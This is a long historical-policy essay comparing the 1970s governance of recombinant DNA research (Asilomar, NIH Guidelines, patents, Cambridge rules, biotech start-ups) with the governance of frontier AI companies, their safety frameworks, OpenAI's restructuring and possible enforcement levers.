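Newspapers had suggested that insulin-producing bacteria might colonize people and upset their hormones. At a workshop in Pasadena in April 1980, scientists calculated what would happen if almost everything went wrong. They assumed that engineered bacteria replaced all the normal *E. coli* in a person's gut and devoted 30 per cent of their protein production to the precursor of insulin, and that all of it was absorbed into the blood. The person would gain 0.6 units of insulin a day, on top of the 25 to 30 units the body normally makes.

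The same method gave a less reassuring result for interferon, a protein that doctors were testing against cancer, so each product needed its own calculation. Bacteria might release about 70 micrograms of it, equal to the highest daily dose then in use, and nobody knew what long-term exposure would do.

#### Where the evidence ran out

These findings make a good case for relaxing the rules on K-12, but a weaker one for other organisms. In April 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment warned that all the risk experiments had involved a single genus of bacteria, and that other likely hosts, such as yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, might need separate assessments. Less than three months later, the NIH exempted a few other hosts along with K-12.

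Even with excellent evidence, the NIH would still have had to decide how much risk to accept. The Office distinguished the size of a risk, which scientists can estimate, from its acceptability, which is a political judgement. The RAC made such a judgement when it approved copying genetic material from the foot-and-mouth disease virus, in a project involving Genentech. According to the Office, the RAC approved the work because the expected benefit to millions of animals outweighed the possible hazard. As the expected benefits grow, a committee can reasonably approve more experiments without changing its estimate of the danger. Wright's explanation and the official one can therefore both be true of the same decision.

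### The proposal to make the rules voluntary

In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal from the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice. They wanted to lower containment for most experiments and abolish all penalties for breaking the rules.

Berg wrote to support them. He said that the data and experience of the past six years had removed his early concerns, and that government interference in research now worried him more than the experiments did. He thus cited both evidence and an interest in scientific freedom, but did not mention commerce.

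The RAC asked a working group chaired by Susan Gottesman, an NIH scientist, to review the Guidelines. The group did not agree that the Guidelines should become voluntary. Baltimore offered a compromise in September, and the RAC turned it into a draft that the NIH published on 4 December. The draft replaced the bans with warnings against copying toxin genes or giving organisms new drug resistance. Three days later the NIH published an alternative from Gottesman, which kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of some experiments. At its February 1982 meeting the RAC chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3, and the NIH adopted it in April, as Johnson records.

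This vote fits poorly with a simple version of Wright's thesis. If scientists had wanted only to get rid of burdensome rules, Baltimore and Campbell's proposal would have done that, but the RAC rejected it decisively. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, calls the outcome a moderate course. In his view, keeping the committee provided expert advice and reassured the public and policymakers.

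Yet the result placed little burden on companies, since privately funded ones could ignore the rules under either proposal. Companies even had a reason to want official rules to survive. The Office of Technology Assessment expected courts to treat the Guidelines as the standard of care in negligence suits, which would help a company that had followed them. The vote shows that most members wanted to keep some compulsory oversight of publicly funded science, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would have imposed a burdensome rule on industry.

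### Which advisers had company ties

Comparing the votes of RAC members who had company ties with the votes of those who did not would test the commercial explanation, but the NIH did not publish the information needed to do this. Members reported their finances to the NIH office that administered the Guidelines, and the office kept the details confidential. The Pink Sheet's *NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Members' Potential Conflicts of Interest*, a report in a drug industry newsletter, describes a petition asking for members to disclose relevant conflicts. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, submitted the petition in the early 1990s, when Bernadine Healy was NIH director. Members' financial interests were still not public then, a decade after the 1982 vote.

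The conflicts of interest on record are mostly scientific. The early RAC drew its members from molecular biology and related fields, and one critic complained that a draft of the Guidelines seemed tailored to experiments that scientists were already planning. But only a few members were working with recombinant DNA. The government responded by adding people from other fields. By September 1980, nine members specialized in molecular biology or related subjects, seven came from other sciences, and eight came from areas such as law, public policy and public health. Local biosafety committees had a stricter rule that barred members from reviewing projects in which they had a direct financial interest.

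The record does not establish which of the 20 people who voted in February 1982 had company ties, or whether those ties made any difference, so neither critics nor the NIH's defenders can show whether commercial interests decided the vote.

### The British comparison

Britain offers a partial test because its scientists had the same evidence but a different kind of committee. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), Britain's counterpart to the RAC, included trade union representatives who spoke for laboratory workers. Fredrickson contrasts the Americans' long written code with the British preference for minimum rules developed case by case, rather like common law.

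Between 1976 and 1978 British policy differed from American policy, partly because of the unions. After that, worries about international competition outweighed the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies became similar again. Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) treats these changes in both countries as part of a wider turn towards deregulation in the late 1970s and 1980s.

The early difference supports part of Wright's argument. British and American scientists were reading the same papers, so who sat on the committee must have mattered as well as the data. The later convergence is harder to interpret. Walters notes that several industrialized countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which could have happened because they were all competing for the same industry or because they were all learning that K-12 was safe. Russell found that scientists were well organized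 internationally and generally kept the dominant say in decisions despite the political controversy, which also counts against the idea that companies simply took control away from them.

A country with active research but little prospect of a biotechnology industry would make a better test. If it relaxed its rules as quickly as Britain and the United States did, evidence would be a more likely cause than commercial interests. But Russell found that other countries often borrowed and modified the American and British safeguards, so a government might have loosened its rules only because the country it had copied them from had done so.

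### Telling the two explanations apart

The evidence explains the general direction of the changes well, especially for K-12, the best-studied strain. Interests better explain why the NIH stopped central monitoring and extended exemptions to other strains, and why companies never came under the compulsory rules. Some of those interests were academic, and much of the commercial money came after the NIH had dismantled most of the controls. Walters cites industry figures showing that drug companies' research spending rose from $1.5 billion in 1980 to $22.4 billion in 2000. Expected profits can still influence people before the money arrives.

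The two explanations imply different outcomes when a rule becomes expensive to follow, for AI developers as well as for biologists.

| Question | If evidence drives the changes | If interests drive the changes |
|---|---|---|
| When do the rules loosen? | After tests lower the estimated risk | When the rules begin to cost sales, investment or a lead over rivals |
| Which rules loosen? | Those covering risks that someone has tested | The most expensive ones, whether or not anyone has tested the risk |
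| What follows a worrying test result? | Stricter rules, even at a high cost | A delay, an exception or a more lenient threshold |
| Who supports loosening? | People with and without a financial stake | Mainly people with a financial stake |

AI developers have already revised their safety frameworks. On the evidence-based account, we would expect a developer that drops a safeguard to have new test results that outsiders can examine, and to limit the change to the danger those tests covered. On Wright's account, the developer is more likely to cite competition as the reason, and governments that want the industry in their own countries are more likely to accept the change.

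Developers would also find it harder than biologists did to build up the kind of evidence that justified the K-12 exemption. Thousands of laboratories used that one strain for years, so each result added to what scientists knew about it. An AI company regularly replaces its models with more capable ones, and a reassuring test of an old model may be little evidence that its successor is safe.

As the biologists' rules became more expensive, research was also making the danger look smaller, so scientists who followed the evidence and companies that followed their interests usually wanted the same thing. The biologists never had to decide whether to keep an expensive rule that was clearly needed. An AI developer could face that decision if its models become more dangerous just as its safeguards become more expensive. On Wright's account, the developer would then weaken the safeguards, while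 on the evidence-based account it would keep them. The relaxations of 1978 to 1982 cannot show which account is right.

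## The view that self-governance protected the scientists from the start

Wright's account of commercial pressure mostly concerns the years after Asilomar. Other critics doubt that the scientists were ever disinterested. They argue that those who called for the moratorium already had an interest in protecting their freedom to choose their own research.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut are prominent proponents of this view. They set it out with the bioengineer Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), when biologists were treating Asilomar as a model for governing gene editing. They argue that experts first narrow the question to the risks they know best, such as the escape of a dangerous organism from a laboratory, which was the focus at Asilomar. Once everyone accepts that question,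 molecular biologists look like the only people qualified to answer it. If outsiders ask something else, such as who will profit, experts can dismiss them as not understanding the science. The experts therefore stay in charge, even though the resulting rules may be strict and sincerely meant.

Berg wrote in 2008 that Asilomar had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and colleagues object that this treats pushing research to its limits as a right that only a technical danger can restrict. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that the approach may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites the historian Charles Weiner among those who fault Asilomar's participants for treating risk too technically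 and leaving out ethical and social questions.

The scientists were open about wanting to avoid outside control. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg on researchers who "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". But they could also have wanted to avoid an epidemic, so the remark shows that they had an interest in self-governance without showing that they acted because of it.

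### The patent application filed during the moratorium

Yi used Stanford's patent correspondence to trace when commercial interests first appeared. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that scientists had copied animal genes in bacteria, and that such bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. Boyer, Stanley Cohen of Stanford, and Berg's graduate student John Morrow had done the work. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and proposed a patent. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits from their research to private industry.

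On 24 June Cohen gave Stanford a formal description of the invention, naming himself and Boyer as the inventors. The Berg letter, which both men signed, appeared a month later. Stanford filed the patent application in November, while the moratorium was in force.

The patent application was already in preparation when the inventors endorsed the pause, but that does not show they endorsed it for gain. Signing did not obviously help the application, and the moratorium restricted new plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance, which was Cohen's field. Reimers hurried the filing because a legal deadline was close. Cohen also told Stanford's patent attorney that he would not profit personally. He thought the proceeds of publicly funded research should go to the university rather than become a windfall for businesses.

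The secrecy is harder to defend. On 10 February 1975, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported on a discussion with Stanford biochemists about how other scientists would see the university's motives, given that it was seeking a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". The group considered abandoning the patent, handing it to an outside body, or carrying on as planned. According to Yi, Berg worried that publicity about the patent could derail the safety discussions.

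Most people at Asilomar therefore debated the rules without knowing that a leading university had a financial stake in the technique. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiments, asked Cohen about the patent during the conference and said Cohen refused to discuss it. Helling and Morrow had declined to sign papers giving up any claim to be co-inventors. Morrow also asked how anyone could patent methods developed mainly with NIH money.

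When scientists challenged Cohen at an MIT symposium in June 1976, he replied that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH Guidelines. This was reasonable, since the Guidelines did not otherwise bind privately funded companies, and a patent owner can refuse to license a careless company. But a patent owner earns money by granting licences, so it has a reason not to be too strict. Reimers had told the NIH in August 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' responsible conduct, not patent rights.

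Yi finds little evidence that patenting made the research safer. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After learning of the breach, they kept studying the bacteria they had made with it for weeks, and eventually destroyed them. To a writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time, it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". However, the Guidelines already applied to that university, so the episode is better evidence of weak enforcement than of the effect of licences.

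### What the organizers left off the agenda

Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings. The organizers had not always been so strict. Berg had invited a scientist who had written about gene therapy to a smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses, and he was corresponding with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the moral issues. People outside science were discussing these issues too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a debate about the biological future of humanity that began in the 1960s and was at its height when recombinant DNA arrived.

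The organizers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had lectured on how governments and companies might use genetic engineering. One organizer asked him about the risks of organisms that combined animal and bacterial DNA. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and the organizers did not invite him.

Janet Mertz, the student who gave up her thesis project in Berg's laboratory, had taken Signer's course. She later said she had largely held "the radical point of view that we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering", and that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit. One of the first people to stop an experiment therefore did so partly for reasons that the conference later excluded. Her case is also evidence that self-protection doesn't explain all the early restraint, because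 she gave up a chance to be the first person to clone a gene and gained no authority in return.

Jasanoff and colleagues list other omissions. The scientists left out the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess it, and they ignored patents and the effects on farmers. When companies later wanted to release such organisms, activists had to sue to make officials comply with existing environmental law. The critics go too far when they say the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up, since the conference statement put off some experiments of more than 10 litres. But Senator Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy" and "making it in private" was mostly fair, because although journalists could watch, the public had no part in choosing the questions.

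This view is hard to test because almost any behaviour can seem to confirm it. Critics can say the scientists accepted some restrictions to keep control, but could have called them selfish if they had refused. The view is easier to test when it is used to predict which subjects a group will avoid.

### The same criticism of AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held an invitation-only meeting at the Asilomar conference centre. The AI researchers, entrepreneurs and other experts who attended produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements about research, ethics and long-term issues.

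Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the organizers copied the worst features of the 1975 conference. The public could read the principles afterwards but had no say in the agenda, and many of the people who wrote them had money invested in AI. Blue and Hogan also accuse the institute of promoting longtermism, the view that we should prioritize preventing catastrophes that would harm people in the distant future. They think this drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination.

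The two meetings erred in almost opposite directions, if the critics are right about both. The experts in 1975 considered only accidents they could picture and left out the distant future, while those in 2017 dwelt on the distant future and neglected present harms. But at both meetings, a small invited group chose the subject.

The complaint about who attended is stronger than the complaint about what they discussed, because the 2017 principles do mention personal data and sharing the benefits of AI widely. Blue and Hogan object that these passages are too vague to show how anyone would put them into practice.

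Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, makes the broader charge that technology companies engage in "ethics-washing", adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid burdensome regulation. He compares them directly with the biologists at Asilomar, who in his view turned a moral question into a technical one to keep their authority.

His most specific example is a European Commission expert group on AI, in which only four of the 52 members were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross. According to Metzinger, industry representatives had the red lines removed. Green likens this to the exclusion of controversial subjects at Asilomar. But the companies' success was temporary, because the European Union's AI Act later banned some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring.

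### Whether a narrow agenda is a fault

A 2025 meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary gives some support to Berg and Baltimore's view that the 1975 conference needed its narrow agenda. About 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, ethicists and members of Indigenous organizations, discussed five broad themes, from bioweapons to the future of biotechnology. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing the support of only 10 per cent of participants.

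Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains why entreaties are less useful to a regulator. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. An entreaty asks somebody else to act, so the people who sign it promise nothing. The low threshold for approval probably mattered as much as the broad agenda, since participants didn't need to agree. Still, the 1975 scientists would have struggled to write containment rules in three and a half days if they had also had to settle the ethics of altering human beings.

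The critics can accept this and still ask who was supposed to deal with the subjects the scientists set aside. The organizers did not pass them to anyone else. A narrow technical meeting is much easier to defend if another body, with different members, is responsible for those subjects.

Some of the original organizers came to share part of the criticism. Many of the organizers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000. According to Blue and Hogan, participants there agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had become too polarized for consensus and commercial conflicts of interest had made scientists' self-governance less legitimate.

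### What the residents of Cambridge changed

The claim that experts kept control of the question fits national policy better than it fits Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of Harvard's planned P3 laboratory from a newspaper story in June 1976. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts how Vellucci and the city council treated the laboratory as a matter of public health, over which cities have wide legal powers. This allowed residents to raise questions that had not been on the agenda at Asilomar. They asked where laboratory waste would go when the sewers overflowed, and whether the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

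The residents' panel that reviewed the evidence approved the NIH Guidelines, and on its advice the city added health monitoring for laboratory workers, banned P4 research and created a permanent biohazards committee. Baltimore wrote to MIT that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that Cambridge was forbidding work that the NIH allowed.

Companies came to accept the city's rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, it helped the city revise its ordinance, agreed to annual inspections and paid the costs of compliance. But it objected to having to reapply for a permit every year, which would have put an expensive building at risk.

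Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but it also valued that Cambridge had already debated recombinant DNA, while neighbouring cities might still ban the work. Another company, the Genetics Institute, met fierce opposition in Somerville and Boston, neither of which had rules yet, before it moved to Cambridge in 1982. By 2024 about 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Outside control did not destroy the industry, though many scientists had feared it would.

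*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* on historical lessons for AI, concludes that the biologists' self-policing was only a small part of a much larger process. It notes that citizens in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other places also debated local rules rather than simply adopting the federal ones.

Yet the Cambridge case supports the critics in one respect, because the panel declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond its scope and considered only safety. Residents had gained a say in the safety of the research but not in its purpose. This may have been because the city had legal power over health but not over the purposes of science. Outsiders were not free of commercial interests either. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled Vellucci saying in private that he would "roast" the company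 at its public hearing but wanted it in Cambridge for the jobs and taxes.

A further reply is that a precaution taken from mixed motives can still be useful. A biologist who stops pipetting bacteria by mouth for fear of a lawsuit is as well protected as one who stops out of conscience. Motives matter more when nobody is checking, and when a group decides which dangers deserve a precaution.

### Which risks AI developers put in their own rules

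If this view is right, AI developers will write rules for dangers that they can define technically, test with their own staff and manage while they keep building models. Green cites research in Silicon Valley that found companies look for ethical practices they have not yet adopted but are "capable of doing". Developers will probably be less willing to write rules about job losses, military contracts, the concentration of wealth and power, or whether to build a system at all, because other people could claim the right to decide those questions.

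Frontier safety frameworks mostly fit this prediction. They typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, all dangers that developers can test for on their own. They do not usually set a level of unemployment, for example, at which the developer would stop.

Persuasion is a useful borderline case because it is partly a technical ability and partly a political problem. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the dangers tracked in its framework and said it would deal with it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. As the critics would expect, that rule limits what customers do, not which models OpenAI builds. But in September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, so developers do not always exclude such subjects.

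The inclusion of AI that escapes human control also counts against a simple version of the view, because this risk concerns the developers' main product, and taking it seriously could require them to stop work on their most valuable models.

Another, more charitable explanation for the list is that developers may have chosen the dangers that could kill the most people. Governments have made a similar choice. The companies' promises at the 2024 Seoul summit concerned severe risks and California's law on frontier AI applies to catastrophes, and developers did not write either one alone.

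A severe danger that calls the developers' own power into question would help separate the two explanations. One example is a small group, possibly including a company's leaders, using advanced AI to seize control of a country. If developers chose dangers only by severity, they should include this one, but they would tend to leave it out if they also wanted to protect their authority. Frameworks typically don't cover it. Developers might have an innocent reason for omitting it, since it is much harder to test for than a model's ability to help make a weapon, but the biologists gave a similar reason for leaving subjects off the agenda at Asilomar.

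## Who could enforce restraint in university biology and in company-led AI

A group's motives for writing a rule matter less if somebody can punish members who break it. In 1974 most of the biologists who could have broken the moratorium worked in universities, where they depended on one public agency for funding and on each other for materials and recognition. Most of the people who could break a similar agreement in AI work for companies funded by investors and customers. The contrast is broadly right, but much of the research behind AI came from universities, and biologists became harder to punish once they had companies of their own.

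### What kept university biologists in line

The NIH's strongest source of power over biologists was its near-monopoly on research money. Grants run out after a few years, so a biologist who angered the agency would soon have to ask it for more. Universities could lose funds too, which gave them a reason to control careless researchers. The NIH sometimes punished people who broke its rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. The NIH found that he had violated its rules, and he lost grants.

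Scientists could also restrain each other because they relied on each other's skills. Janet Mertz had little experience with animal cells, so in March 1971 Berg recommended her for a summer course that Pollack taught at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State. According to Yi, Mertz told the class that she planned to copy SV40 genes in bacteria, and Pollack immediately objected. Berg's doubts about the experiment began with that class. A company with a similar plan would have had good reason to keep it secret.

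Journals helped to expose breaches because a paper had to describe the experiment. Withholding materials was a weaker check. Laboratories got many plasmids and viruses from colleagues, who could refuse a request, but a plasmid copies itself inside bacteria, so anyone who had received one sample could grow more and pass it on.

These means of enforcement sometimes failed even when all of them were available, as when researchers in San Francisco used an uncertified plasmid in the race to clone the insulin gene.

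### How biologists found other sources of money

The social scientist Martin Kenney describes in *Biotechnology and the Creation of a New Economic Space* how companies grew out of university laboratories. Boyer and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded Genentech in January 1976 with $100,000 from the investment firm Kleiner Perkins. For about two years the company ran its cloning experiments in Boyer's university laboratory, and some of his postdoctoral researchers became its first employees. Genentech therefore began inside an institution that had to follow the NIH Guidelines. Once a company had its own laboratory and money, the NIH could not enforce the Guidelines by withdrawing funding.

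The safety controversy may have helped the new companies. Kenney writes that publicity about the hazards attracted venture capitalists and may have discouraged established drug companies from taking over the technology.

Genentech sold shares to the public in 1980, when it had no products on the market. The price rose from $35 to more than $80 on the first day. Entrepreneurs started 19 biotechnology companies between 1971 and 1978, but 18 in 1980 alone and 33 in 1981. The number fell to four in 1983, mainly because a recession had made it hard to sell shares in new firms. *Recombinant DNA* (Yih, 1980), an article in the magazine *Science for the People*, put the combined paper value of Genentech and three other companies at more than $500 million.

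Few leading professors wanted to give up a secure university post, so start-ups put them on scientific advisory boards and paid them in shares. Several became multimillionaires. Walter Gilbert of Harvard chaired Biogen's board, whose nine members together owned 15 per cent of the company. David Jackson, who had worked in Berg's laboratory on joining SV40 to a plasmid, headed the board of Genex.

These professors still needed grants, so the NIH could still set conditions on their university work. Peer pressure probably weakened more. In 1974 a young biologist who cut corners risked the disapproval of senior scientists, few of whom could make money from the result. By 1980 some of those senior scientists owned shares in companies that would benefit from faster work.

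Companies could also bypass journals. In January 1980 Gilbert and another Biogen adviser, Charles Weissmann, announced that they had made interferon in bacteria. According to Yih, Weissmann had barely presented the work to scientists before speaking to the press. Shares in two companies that owned parts of Biogen rose the next day. An investment service commented that other companies had no incentive to announce their early successes.

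Laboratories still controlled access to materials, but they began using that control to settle who owned the results. Around 1984 they started asking borrowers to sign forms. Genentech's form required borrowers to get its consent before publishing, which the company promised not to withhold unreasonably. By contrast, the Cambridge laboratory of Cesar Milstein, who had co-invented a method of making pure antibodies, asked borrowers not to patent any products they made with its cells.

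Federal grants remained a major source of research money even as private investment grew. The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1988) counted 403 specialist companies and estimated that American industry was spending $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year on biotechnology research. Federal agencies spent about $2.7 billion in 1987, of which the NIH provided $2.3 billion. These figures are approximate because agencies and companies defined biotechnology differently, but they suggest that the NIH could still discipline universities more than a decade after the moratorium, even though it had lost its earlier reach over almost the whole field.

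The FDA could still enforce some restraint on companies developing medicines, because they needed its approval. Kenney notes that getting a drug approved often cost more than a start-up could afford, so most start-ups made agreements with large drug companies.

### How far frontier AI began in companies

AI has academic roots as well. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, came from Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students. Google bought their start-up the following year, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says universities and companies divided the work for decades before a few companies began to dominate. Industry produced 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021.

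AI moved from universities to companies, as biotechnology did, but before anyone had agreed on safety rules. Company researchers also made some of the basic discoveries. In 2017, a team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Kenney warned against comparing biotechnology too closely with electronics, where industrial laboratories made many of the central advances. Frontier AI looks more like electronics in this respect.

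Companies now build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes 87 of 95 notable models in 2025 to industry and only one to a university working without a company. These counts depend partly on the judgement of the research group Epoch AI, which decides which models are notable. In the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of computing power rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent.

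Researchers are less concentrated in companies than computing power is. Universities produced 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024, and industry produced less than 12 per cent. Stanford HAI also reports that 63 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry that year, down from a peak of 77 per cent in 2022 according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, a commentary on the survey. Many people who understand the technology therefore work outside the developers and can criticize them without risking their jobs. But few of them have enough computing power to check a developer's claims by repeating its work.

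Developers have also made that checking harder by publishing less. In 2020 about half of notable models came with open training code, but in 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their most demanding models and how much data they used to train them. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. According to a commentary from Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, fell from 58 to 40.

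A developer may have a good safety reason to keep a method secret, since publishing it could help others build dangerous models. But secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to notice when the developer breaks a promise.

### What happened to OpenAI's non-profit control

OpenAI is the most important exception to the claim that frontier AI began in companies. It started as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for staff and computing power. Microsoft then invested more than $13 billion, according to The Decoder. The non-profit's board still controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive.

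The board used that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff. Sutskever, the safety researcher Jan Leike and others left over the following months, amid warnings that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety.

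OpenAI then explored new structures that could have weakened or ended the non-profit's control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that non-profits, civil rights groups and labour advocates responded by forming a coalition that grew to more than 60 organizations. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the non-profit would keep control and the business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

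OpenAI also had to negotiate with Microsoft, in talks that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) described as painful. It completed the change in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27 per cent of the new corporation and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing.

State officials did more to secure safety commitments from OpenAI than Microsoft is known to have done. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware produced several such commitments, including a veto for the non-profit over new model releases. The officials had this influence because OpenAI had been a charity, and states oversee what charities do with their assets. They would not have had the same influence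 over a developer that started as an ordinary company.

The veto has a weakness similar to the one Krimsky saw in scientists who owned shares. The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, owns 26 per cent of the business. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Blocking an important model could reduce the foundation's wealth and the money it has for charitable work.

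Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, tried to undo its conversion in court. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Donors have less power than the NIH had, because a scientist has to keep applying for grants, while a company can keep a donation it has already received.

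### Which levers people have used on AI developers

| Lever | University biology in the 1970s | Frontier AI companies | Use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The NIH could stop grants | They depend little on public grants | A former donor sued OpenAI and lost |
| Publication | Scientists needed papers, which could expose a breach | They can sell models without publishing their methods | No clear case |
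| Materials or chips | Colleagues could refuse to share plasmids | They need a continuing supply of chips or rented computing power | US export controls restrict sales to Chinese companies |
| Staff | Junior scientists depended on senior ones | Skilled employees can join a rival | OpenAI's staff helped to restore Altman, and some researchers later resigned over safety |
| Customers | University laboratories had few or none | Users can switch to a rival | They switch, but there is no clear case of them forcing a developer to adopt a major safeguard |
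| Investors | They had little role before the first start-ups | They can refuse the capital that developers need | Microsoft bargained with OpenAI, mainly over commercial terms |
| Insurers | Scientists worried about liability, but insurers had no clear role | They could refuse cover or require safeguards | No clear case |
| The state | It set conditions on grants and approved drugs | It can use charity law, export controls and new AI laws | State officials won safety commitments from OpenAI, and federal officials have held back some models |

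Control over computing power looks like the strongest way to enforce restraint that nobody has fully used. Unlike a plasmid, a chip cannot copy itself, and developers keep needing more. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from cloud companies. A cloud company could therefore stop a developer's training runs much faster than the NIH could cancel a grant.

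But cloud companies have little reason to cut off AI developers. They earn rent from developers, and some also own shares in them. Microsoft, for example, would damage its own investment by cutting off OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026, and they need customers to pay for that. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from several suppliers, so if one refused to serve them, they might just move to another. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, so no outside cloud company could cut them off.

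Governments can act through chip suppliers, as the United States has done with its export controls. Those controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, not to make developers follow safety rules. Nvidia and AMD have also designed chips around the restrictions, and Epoch AI (2026) infers that Chinese companies bought the vast majority of those chips.

Investors and customers have power over OpenAI, which was still losing money when it filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026. An analyst whom O'Brien quotes said the company had few other places to find the capital it needed and appeared to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. This pressure can work against restraint, because a company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that does not. Investors might demand more caution if they expected an accident to be expensive, and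 insurers could do the same through their prices. However, insurers usually base prices on records of past losses, and none exist for a catastrophe caused by frontier AI.

Employees are harder to replace than most investors, but they do not all want the same thing. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to defend the chief executive against the board that was supposed to supervise him. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, which suggests they did not expect their employers to control it on their own.

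Government has the widest reach, but some of its penalties are small. Losing NIH funds could have crippled a university's biology departments in the 1970s. In contrast, California's maximum penalty for breaking a published framework is $1 million, which is tiny for a company like OpenAI, valued at $852 billion when it filed to go public.

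## Whether companies keep voluntary safety rules

Companies sometimes follow safety rules that nobody can enforce. From 1980 the NIH invited biotechnology companies to comply with Guidelines it could not enforce against them, and dozens agreed. To judge such a scheme, we need to know its participation (the share of relevant companies that join), compliance (how far those companies do what the rules require) and strictness (how much the rules require beyond what the companies would have done anyway). Even perfect compliance does little for safety if the most careless companies stay out or the rules require almost nothing.

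### How the NIH's scheme for companies worked

The scheme, Part VI of the Guidelines, copied the arrangements for universities, with changes to protect commercial secrets. A company set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two outsiders to represent the surrounding community. It registered the committee with the NIH, which checked that the members met the Guidelines' requirements. The committee then reviewed the company's experiments.

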